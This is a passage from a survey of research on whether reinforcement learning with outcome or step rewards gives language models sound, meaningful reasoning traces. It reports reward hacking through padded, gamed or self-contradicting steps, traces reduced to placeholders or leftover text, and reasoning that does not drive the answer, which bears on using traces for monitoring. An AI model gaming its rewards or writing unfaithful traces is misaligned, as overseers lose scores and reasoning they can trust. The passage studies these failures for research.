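Qinan Yu and colleagues at Stanford turned two of these tests into numerical scores in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) is based on cutting the trace. Suppose that a model answers the question *q* with a trace of *T* tokens, *t₁* to *t_T*, and the answer *y*. The researchers cut the trace after each token *k* and find the probability that the model would now give the same answer:

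*p_k* = P(*y* | *q*, *t₁*, …, *t_k*)

They compare each of these probabilities with *p_T*, the probability after the whole trace, and average the differences:

CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p_k*, *p_T*), for *k* from 1 to *T*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For probabilities *a* and *b*, it is

JS(*a*, *b*) = H((*a* + *b*)/2) − (H(*a*) + H(*b*))/2

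where H(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*). With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose we cut the pens trace at only four points and compare two models:

| Model | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | Whole trace | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer in the trace | 10% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Knows the answer from the start | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0.004 |

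Each percentage is the probability of answering 30. Both models could write identical text, so someone who read only the traces would not see the difference.

*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) is based on giving the trace to a second model. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, leaving *t′*, and have GPT-4o-mini follow *t′* to an answer *ŷ* twice, with the question and without it:

SR = 1 if *ŷ*(*q*, *t′*) = *ŷ*(*t′*), and 0 otherwise

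The trace "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 =" leads GPT-4o-mini to 30 whether or not it can see the question, so the trace's SR is 1. "Find the total, then subtract the pens given away" leads it to 30 only if it can also see the question, so that trace's SR is 0. SR does not measure soundness, since GPT-4o-mini might follow the false trace "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 =" to 32 both times, which would also score 1. A high score doesn't show that every necessary step is present either, but a low one is good evidence that the trace is too vague to check.

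### What outcome training did to the two measures

The Stanford team trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. They chose tasks where the model had some success but room to improve. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, which means the model's answer to those tasks was largely fixed before the trace began.

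Some traces became useless. On a task that involves rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate grids. The team also trained a Llama model of similar size on the same tasks. Its trace for futoshiki, a number puzzle, was eventually just "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

To test whether the traces helped, the researchers used the same settings to train another copy of the model on each task to answer immediately, without a trace. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model without traces was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either measure ended high, the model with traces was about 18 points more accurate. This is strong evidence that the two measures track something real, because they separate tasks where writing a trace helps from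 tasks where it doesn't.

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a separate experiment on the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards therefore do not always lower CIR and SR. They seem most likely to do so on tasks that a model can learn to solve without writing anything down, which fits Jia and Mu's finding that traces matter more on harder questions.

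### Two remedies and a retest

The Stanford team's first remedy was to train the model on some good traces before RLVR. For eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on these traces with the final answers removed, so that it would learn how to approach the tasks without learning the answers.

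| Example traces before RLVR | Final CIR | Final SR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 | about 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | not stated exactly |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 | roughly 50–63% |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 | roughly 50–63% |

Even two examples improved accuracy, and so did larger sets. But this remedy needs a stronger model or a person to write the traces.

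Their second remedy needs no example traces. It adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR, or reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

The best results came with α or β set to 1. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. In repeated runs with the CIR reward, however, the model learned more slowly at first. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its trace, but SR still improved when the researchers removed any restatement of the question before scoring. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers.

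A separate team, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, later tested both rewards on unfamiliar tasks. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, then tested it on new puzzles of those kinds and on five other kinds:

| Training | Accuracy on the two trained kinds | Accuracy on five other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Outcome reward | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Outcome reward and CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% |
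| Outcome reward and SR | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Outcome reward and CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% |

Adding CIR or SR lowered accuracy by only a few points on the trained puzzles. On unfamiliar puzzles, the model trained with SR still performed well, but the one trained with CIR was less accurate than before any training. This is probably because a model can raise its CIR by withholding every useful fact until the last line, so that cutting the trace any earlier removes them all. The CRoS paper found that rewards of this kind can make traces less informative and reduce exploration and self-correction.

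The paper's own measure, CRoS, keeps all the lines of the trace but shuffles them. The reward is larger if shuffling makes the model's answer less probable. CRoS beats SR on the unfamiliar puzzles by 3 percentage points, or 15 of 500 problems, which could easily be chance. Shuffling also usually moves the line that states the conclusion, so CRoS may share the weakness described in *The Last Word Often Wins*.

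### Training on traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces that were unrelated to the questions they were paired with. They wanted traces that a program could check completely, so they had models find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

Each trace records an A\* search, a standard way to find the shortest path. At every step, the search explores the cell with the lowest value of

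*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the number still needed if there were no walls. Each entry in the trace names a cell, gives its *g* and *h*, and marks it as either newly found or explored. A program replays the search and rejects the trace if any entry breaks the rules, for example by exploring a wall. A valid trace is therefore sound in a very strict sense.

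The models had about 380 million parameters. Each started from random weights and was trained only on a set of 500,000 mazes. Some were trained on just the correct paths, some on the correct traces as well, and others on traces that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so that each trace was a valid search of a different maze.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Right paths, same kind of maze | Valid traces among these | Right paths, unfamiliar caves |
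|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

Models trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot, although they never wrote a valid trace. The result held when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting weights on mazes with loops, and when they shuffled the traces differently. Mixing swapped traces with correct ones lowered accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

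They then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding correct paths. The model trained on correct traces of mazes without loops improved from 79.9% to 89.6% accuracy, and nearly all of its correct paths still came with valid traces. On mazes with loops, the corresponding model improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Models trained on swapped traces reached at least 98.5% accuracy on their own kind of maze and still produced no valid traces.

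On mazes with loops, the share of all attempts with both a right path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%. The theorem of Wen and colleagues predicts that an outcome reward will favour sound traces if they succeed more often than unsound ones. The theorem covers only the questions used in training, so the fall doesn't contradict it, but the expected benefit did not carry over to new mazes of the same kind.

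Valmeekam and colleagues argue that there is no need to make traces meaningful if the aim is accuracy, and that reading meaning into them may mislead people. They also think it unwise to rely on traces for monitoring where safety is critical, and would rather have an outside checker test the answer. They accept that traces can have meaning, but not that traces need it to be useful.

One objection is that a small model trained only on mazes may use its trace very differently from a large model that has learned from human writing. The researchers found support for this objection when they trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a great deal of text, on 50,000 mazes with traces written in plain English. On one harder kind of maze, the model found 99.3% of paths after training on correct traces, 78.2% after training on paths alone and 76.6% after training on swapped traces.

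Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze in this test. Swapped traces beat paths alone on only one, by 0.7% to 0.2%. On familiar mazes, training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 1.3% to 98.0%, but training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing there. Valmeekam and colleagues still call the results largely consistent with their main experiment, because of the rise to 98.0%. The experiments with small models show that a trace can help without being meaningful, but the larger model did better when its traces were meaningful.

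### Reasoning left over from training

Training with an outcome reward does little to remove text that a model no longer uses. Suppose all eight replies to the pens problem in the earlier table began with "Let me picture the boxes." Under GRPO, this sentence would get an advantage of +1.29 in each of the three right replies and −0.77 in each of the five wrong ones. The eight advantages add up to zero apart from rounding, so training would have no overall tendency to remove the sentence. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares such text to organs that evolution left in place after they stopped being useful.

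The essay describes a test on a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Training rewarded the model for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Afterward, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time, often with a trace about other matters. When it had to decide without a trace, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the instructions no longer asked for an analysis.

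The essay concludes that the trace was mostly a leftover and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But a drop of 18 to 26 points is large if guessing would be right about half the time, so the answers may still have depended partly on the trace.

In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) saw a similar progression as models learned a task. They first failed without reasoning, then reasoned but still failed, then reasoned successfully, and finally solved the task without writing out the reasoning. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that even the "Wait" interruptions in a model's reasoning may be unnecessary. Removing an internal signal behind these interruptions in several models cut them by about half but did not change accuracy.

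A penalty for long traces would probably remove much of the leftover text, but *Vestigial reasoning in RL* warns that it could also push models to compress useful reasoning into a form that people can't read.

### Finding the steps that matter

If only some steps affect the answer, readers would benefit from knowing which ones. Du and colleagues, who compared the two sentences beginning with "Alternatively", called a step consequential if it changed the chance of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, on mathematics traces by Qwen3-1.7B, fewer than 2% of steps qualified.

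A hint can make the steps matter even less. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, 58% of the model's traces contained at least one consequential step. Adding a hint that favoured one answer reduced this to 15%. A trace might pass Anthropic's test by mentioning the hint, even though nothing in the trace changed the answer.

Du and colleagues then had other language models pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. Models without special training did poorly. The researchers also trained models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that the stronger ones rated most important. In traces that ended in wrong answers, 55–60% of these steps were consequential, close to the best result that measurement noise allowed, compared with only 8–16% in traces that ended in right answers.

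Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step is easier to find in a failed trace. A model that gets a question wrong often makes up its answer at the very end, so a reader can do fairly well by picking the line that states the answer. In a successful trace, the consequential step is more likely to be the one where the model works out how to solve the problem, which is harder to spot.

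## Rewarding each step

To penalise the 38 in "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30", a developer needs a way to score each step, and people cannot read the millions of traces a model writes during training. Developers usually label a limited number of steps and train a *step reward model* to score the rest. DeepSeek tried this and gave up, citing cost and reward hacking, but other researchers have continued.

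### How a step reward model works

Most step reward models are language models retrained for a different job. The model reads the question and the trace up to the end of a step, then gives a score *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Training compares this score with a label *y*, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

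−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

For the false step "3 × 12 = 38", a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 2.3.

To compare whole traces, the developer has to combine each trace's step scores into one, for example by multiplying them. A sound trace for the pens problem whose two steps score 0.95 and 0.98 gets 0.93, while the trace with 38 in it gets 0.02 if its steps score 0.05 and 0.40. The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, but it also falls as traces get longer. Five steps at 0.98 give 0.90, and twenty give 0.67. Averaging the scores avoids this, but many high scores can then offset a low one. Other developers use the lowest score in the trace.

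The simplest use of these scores is to choose among finished replies. The model answers a question many times, and a program returns the reply with the highest score. If the scores are accurate, this method, unlike a majority vote, favours a sound trace over a flawed one that reaches the same answer.

The scores can also serve as a training reward. A developer can average them and add the result to the outcome reward, or give each step's tokens their own reward. The developer can also have the model write several candidates for the next step, keep the one with the best score, continue from there, and train the model on the finished trace.

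### A first comparison on school-level problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested several of these uses with a 70-billion-parameter language model on word problems from GSM8K.

To train their step reward model, the researchers had people read 1,560 of the language model's solutions and mark the first major mistake in each. The steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as wrong, which produced 9,856 labels. The researchers also trained an *outcome reward model*, which scores steps too but learns from final answers alone. All the steps in a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, and as wrong if it wasn't.

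The researchers trained some models that had seen only five worked examples and others that had first learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. Raters then read the traces for 200 correct answers from each system. Each range in the table runs from the trace error rate counting only errors that both raters found to the rate counting errors that at least one rater found.

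| Starting point | Reward in training | Selection | Wrong answers | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Five examples | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
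| Human solutions | None | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human solutions | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

Under a majority vote, a model trained on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained on human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning traces differed more than their accuracy did. One trace reached the right answer even though it included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

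In the paper's best-known comparison, the trace error rate was 12.4% with a direct outcome reward and 3.8% with a step reward. The difference is less certain than it looks because the raters' ranges overlap. The two systems also had different starting points, so the 3.8% can't be credited to the step reward alone. A model that began with human solutions and then trained directly on final answers had a trace error rate of 3.7%.

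The researchers were surprised that the outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. This would explain why the trace error rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when training used the outcome reward model instead of checking final answers directly.

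A scorer can learn about steps in this way only if false steps usually lead to wrong answers. That is common in mathematics, but Uesato and colleagues warn that it may not hold elsewhere. For example, an assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction might get higher ratings by steering them towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. The researchers argue that rating each action separately would avoid this, because an action would then earn nothing for its effect on later ratings.

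### Harder problems and far more labels

The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear gain in accuracy from grading each step (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). They used models based on GPT-4 and problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

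To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current step reward model. Each of these contained at least one mistake that the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this made labeling 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

The step reward model scored each solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, then selected the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than majority voting or an outcome reward model did, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent American science and mathematics exams, its accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

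Lightman and colleagues name three differences between their study and DeepMind's: a more capable base model, much more human feedback and harder problems. OpenAI had about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind. DeepMind's step reward model also started as a copy of its outcome reward model and then learned from a small set of human labels, so it is not surprising that the two models selected answers about equally well.

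The two reward models at OpenAI were trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test with smaller models. They used the large step reward model in place of human labellers and trained three small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. The model trained on step labels did best. The second was trained only on whether the large model had found any error in a solution. It did better than the third, which was trained only on whether the final answer was right, probably because the final-answer labels counted solutions with flawed reasoning as good when their answers were correct.

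Neither experiment tested training with a step reward, because the model that wrote the solutions stayed the same throughout. The results show that step labels help find right answers, but the researchers judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so there is no trace error rate to compare with DeepMind's.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Because human labels are expensive, many developers now produce step labels automatically. They stop a trace after a step, have a model continue it several times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. If *K* of *N* do, the step's *soft label* is *K*/*N*. Its *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

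These labels measure how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model writes "3 × 12 = 38" and continues from there eight times. If six continuations correct the mistake and reach the right answer, 30, the false step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. The opposite error is also common. On a difficult problem, a correct first step may get a low label because the model usually fails later.

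With hard labels, sampling more continuations makes a false step more likely to get a positive label. If a model recovers from a false step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, with eight continuations and 97% with 32. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, reports that steps with a positive label but very few successful continuations act like mislabelled wrong steps and harm training.

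Soft labels are noisy when they are estimated from few samples. If the model succeeds from a step exactly half the time, eight continuations will give that step a label of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25 in 29% of cases. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count of successes instead of an exact probability, so that 75 successes in 100 carry more weight than 3 in 4. This accounts for chance variation, but a false step from which the model reliably recovers would still get a high label.

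Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Larger models did not produce better labels, perhaps because they recover from mistakes more often.

The researchers then tried to repair the labels in two stages. First, a judge reads each continuation that reached the correct answer. If the continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled, it no longer counts as a success. In the pens example, the false step's label would fall from 0.75 to 0. But a continuation that changed 38 to 30 would still count if it contained no explicit correction.

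The second stage trains a step reward model on the repaired labels and then compares the model's scores with those labels. Where a score and its label differ by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. This assumes that when the two differ that much, the score is more likely than the label to be correct.

| Labels used in training | Average score on ProcessBench | Right answers when choosing among 8 |
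|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the judge's corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

One worked solution contained the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37). The first model scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model scored it 35.8. In the last column of the table, however, the model trained on unrepaired labels chose worse answers than the answering model gave in a single careful attempt (72.7%), and the final model only matched a majority vote (75.8%). Xie, Xu and colleagues did not test their step reward models as a reward in training, where errors in the scores matter more.

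### What goes wrong when step scores become the reward

A step reward model that ranks finished traces well can still fail as a training reward. The table lists three ways this can happen, with fixes researchers have proposed.

| Failure | Example in the pens problem | Why it can pay | Proposed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed scores | "3 × 12 = 38", in wording that the scorer tends to accept | The scorer makes errors that a model can learn to exploit | Use scores only to select training traces, or check claims with a program |
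| Padding | "There are 3 boxes. Each box holds 12 pens. So 12 pens are in each box." | Easy true steps raise the average score | Use a reward that extra steps cannot increase |
| Steps that clash | "36 − 6 = 30, 12 − 6 = 6, so 6 pens remain" | Each calculation is right in isolation | Score each step in light of the earlier ones, and also reward the right answer |

Padding a trace with trivial steps can raise its average score without fixing a bad step. For example, a four-step trace with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.70. Adding six trivial steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.85.

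Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, saw this happen when they added the average step score to the outcome reward. Replies grew longer and more repetitive, and accuracy fell. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.9% when trained on the outcome reward alone. The loss was larger for a small Llama model, which averaged 15.7% compared with 23.6%. The step reward model came from the Qwen family, so the Llama model's traces were probably less like those the reward model had learned to score.

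Clashing steps appeared in Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, who trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. Instead of using a learned scorer, a program compared each step with the calculations in a reference solution. The reward was

*R* = *λ* × (share of steps that match) + (1 − *λ*) × (1 if the answer is right, 0 otherwise)

with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

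| Weight on steps (*λ*) | Right answers | Valid traces | Average difference in length from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |

Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy but the worst traces. The paper's measurements show that this reward led to fewer valid steps, although its abstract states that it led to more. The traces often repeated steps or contradicted themselves because the program checked each calculation separately and nothing penalised contradictions between them. Adding a small outcome reward raised the share of valid traces from 22% to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

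These figures are tentative because the researchers trained each model only once and checked validity on 45 questions. The reward also favours solutions that follow the same steps as the reference. A model could subtract 6 pens from one box and then add the other two boxes, writing "12 − 6 = 6, 6 + 24 = 30". This reasoning is sound, but its first step does not match a reference that begins with 36.

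### Filtering traces and linking steps to the answer

Ye and colleagues instead keep the step scores out of the reward. Their method, PROF, has the model write more replies than training needs and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It discards the right answers with the lowest average step scores, along with those that have only one step or too many. Depending on the version, it discards wrong answers at random or removes those with the highest-scoring steps. The remaining replies receive an ordinary outcome reward.

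With the best version, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 49.9% with the outcome reward alone. Its trace error rate on test problems, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 6%, compared with 8% with the outcome reward alone. Before training, the rate was 26% in a separate sample. If the samples are comparable, most of the drop in the error rate came from the outcome reward, which would support Wen and colleagues' argument that rewarding right answers also favours sound traces.

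The filter is fairly weak. When it discarded half of the right answers in that earlier sample, it removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from discarding at random. At that rate, 26 flawed traces in 100 would become about 9 in 50, or 18%. A model could still benefit from writing traces that score well, but less directly than when the scores are part of the reward.

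Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, kept step scores as the reward and changed what they mean. Their reward model estimates *hₜ*, the probability that a trace first goes irreparably wrong at step *t*, given that the earlier steps were fine. The probability that a trace of *T* steps never goes wrong is then

*S* = (1 − *h₁*) × (1 − *h₂*) × … × (1 − *h_T*)

and the reward for step *t* is log(1 − *hₜ*). Added together, the step rewards equal log *S*, so the total depends on the chance that the whole trace succeeds. A step with *hₜ* = 0.05 earns about −0.05, and one with *hₜ* = 0.95 earns about −3. No step can earn more than zero, so padding cannot raise the total.

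In the experiments, ordinary step rewards kept rising while accuracy fell and the text became almost entirely repetitive. The new reward avoided this. The model trained with it reached 77.8% on 500 MATH problems without any check of the final answer during training, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary step reward model and 76.2% for an outcome reward.

However, this reward model learns to treat every trace with a right answer as free of error. During its training, both steps of a trace that went from 38 to 30 would count as good reasoning. Zhang and colleagues showed that step rewards can be made stable, but they did not check whether the steps in the trained models' traces were correct, so it is unclear whether those traces are sounder.

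### Checking claims with a program

In some subjects, a program can check the steps as reliably as it checks the answer. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used chess, where a strong engine can evaluate any position. They first trained models on 10,000 artificial traces in a fixed format. Each trace lists three moves, what each captures, how play is predicted to continue and the estimated chance of winning, and ends with a choice. Because every claim has a set place, a program can extract it and compare it with the rules or the engine's analysis.

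The researchers call their method verifiable process supervision (VPS). Its reward is

*R* = format reward + answer reward + *λ* Σₖ *wₖrₖ*

where *rₖ* is the score for one kind of claim and *wₖ* is its weight. The weights change during training to favour whatever the model does badly. If *μₖ* is its recent average score on claim *k*, the weight is proportional to exp((1 − *μₖ*)/*τ*), with a minimum so that no claim is neglected. With *τ* = 0.5 and two kinds of claim on which the model averages 0.9 and 0.4, the weights are 27% and 73%.

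They compared VPS with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, and repeated the test on GSM8K with a smaller model:

| Test | Format training only | Then outcome reward | Then VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: finds the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B: move fits its own analysis | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B: finds the best move | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
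| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B: move fits its own analysis | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: right answer | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: calculations correct | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B: answer fits its trace | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

With only an outcome reward, the Llama model's choice contradicted its own estimates in nearly 70% of positions. It could find good moves while writing an analysis that supported other moves. VPS removed almost all these contradictions without reducing accuracy. It also reduced the errors in the models' estimates of the chance of winning, which had risen sharply under the outcome reward.

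This is the clearest evidence here that a step reward can improve traces without lowering accuracy, but the researchers mostly measured the kinds of claim they had rewarded. A calculation can also be correct but wrong for the question, as "36 + 6 = 42" is in the pens problem. And a model could choose its move first, then write an analysis that gives that move the highest chance of winning, so the consistency scores do not show that the traces are faithful.

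VPS also needs traces in a fixed format and a reliable source of correct values. In chess, an engine provides those values, but legal arguments and medical explanations have no comparable source.

### Rubrics for individual steps

For less regular traces, a judge can replace the program. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first measured how often an outcome reward credits the wrong steps. They had a language model judge every step in 1,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. In solutions with right answers, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

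The 18.2% is a share of steps. The trace error rate was much higher, since half of the solutions with right answers (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. The judge probably made mistakes, because it found no errors in 18 solutions with wrong answers.

The method gives each problem its own rubric. GPT-5 solves the problem several times, compares its right and wrong attempts, and lists steps that a good solution should contain, mistakes to avoid, and optional insights that earn a bonus. During training, a smaller judge model decides which items apply to each reply and which step each item belongs to. The program then compares each step's score with the scores for the same step in other replies, and adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage.

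The earlier group of eight replies to the pens problem shows the effect. Suppose the rubric credits a first step that arrives at 36. Four replies do this and four do not, so their normalised step scores are +1 and −1:

| Reply | First step | Outcome advantage | Step score | Total for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right answer) | 3 × 12 = 36 | +1.29 | +1 | +2.29 |
| 3 (right answer) | 3 × 12 = 38 | +1.29 | −1 | +0.29 |
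| 4 (wrong answer) | 3 × 12 = 36 | −0.77 | +1 | +0.23 |
| 5 (wrong answer) | 3 × 12 = 38 | −0.77 | −1 | −1.77 |

With the outcome reward alone, this group pushed the model towards writing 38. Now the total for "3 × 12 = 36" is about +2.8, counting reply 6, which also begins with it, and the total for "3 × 12 = 38" is about −1.5. The false step in reply 3 still gets a small positive advantage, but it is much smaller than before. If all eight replies had contained the same mistake, their scores for that step would have been equal and the rubric would have had no effect on it.

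The new method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 72.5%. Under the same recipe, training with the outcome reward gave 67.3%, and using the rubrics to score each reply as a whole gave 69.0%. Without the comparison of steps across replies, the new method's accuracy fell to 56.8% and the model began putting its whole solution in one step.

The evidence on soundness is weaker. With step rewards, the model gave 14 right answers on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, all with sound traces according to the judge. With whole-reply rubric scores, it gave 12 right answers, 10 of them with sound traces. The difference of two flawed traces could easily be chance, and most of the gain came from answering more problems correctly. The researchers did not report this count for a model trained only on final answers, so the test does not show whether step rewards made the model's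 reasoning sounder than an outcome reward would.

A larger sample of 960 replies gives better evidence about padding. After training with whole-reply scores, 48.1% of replies got stuck in loops of repeated checking and rewriting, compared with 26.5% after training with step scores. Xie, Zhao and colleagues attribute the loops to rubrics that rewarded visible effort, although the untrained model looped more often, in 56.8% of replies.

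The judge agreed with the researchers on 89.3% of rubric items, and on which step an item belonged to in 80.7% of cases, so some credit goes to the wrong steps. The judge also has to read every reply during training. Training with a much smaller judge still gave an average accuracy of 71.0%, so the method may not need a large one for mathematics. The method requires replies with numbered steps, and if a model puts several operations under one number, they all get the same reward.

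## Grading whole proofs and checking them by computer

Some mathematics problems, such as "Prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even," state the conclusion. The model has to supply only the argument, so a program can't grade the reply by comparing its answer with a key. A proof fails if it reaches the true conclusion through false steps, whereas such reasoning would earn full reward on a problem graded only by its final answer.

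An answer to a proof problem is correct only if its reasoning is sound. The trace that the model writes first may still contain unsound reasoning, such as false starts that never reach the finished proof. Proofs are also harder to grade than final answers, because a person or program has to follow the whole argument. Developers have tried training a language model to grade proofs, and having models write proofs in a language that a program can check.

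### A grader that has to name the faults

DeepSeek left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training because it had no reliable way to grade them. In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, described how the company had trained a grader, which they call a verifier. Unlike a step reward model, this verifier reads a whole proof, lists its faults and gives it one of three scores:

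- 1 if the proof is complete and justifies every step
- 0.5 if the overall argument is sound but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning to match those scores. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the reward for a correctly formatted reply is

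1 − |*s′* − *s*|

This reward ignores the list of faults. Suppose a model argues that the sum of two odd numbers is always even because 1 + 3 = 4 and 3 + 5 = 8. An expert gives this 0, because two examples don't prove a general claim. A verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward, even if its stated reason is that 3 + 5 is not 8. The verifier has then reached the right score by inventing a fault, just as a model can reach a correct answer through a flawed trace.

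Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to check the first one's reports. Experts scored a set of reports on whether the faults they listed were real and justified the verdict, and the second verifier learned to predict those scores. The researchers multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second verifier's score, so a report that invented a fault in a correct step such as 3 + 5 = 8 could earn no reward.

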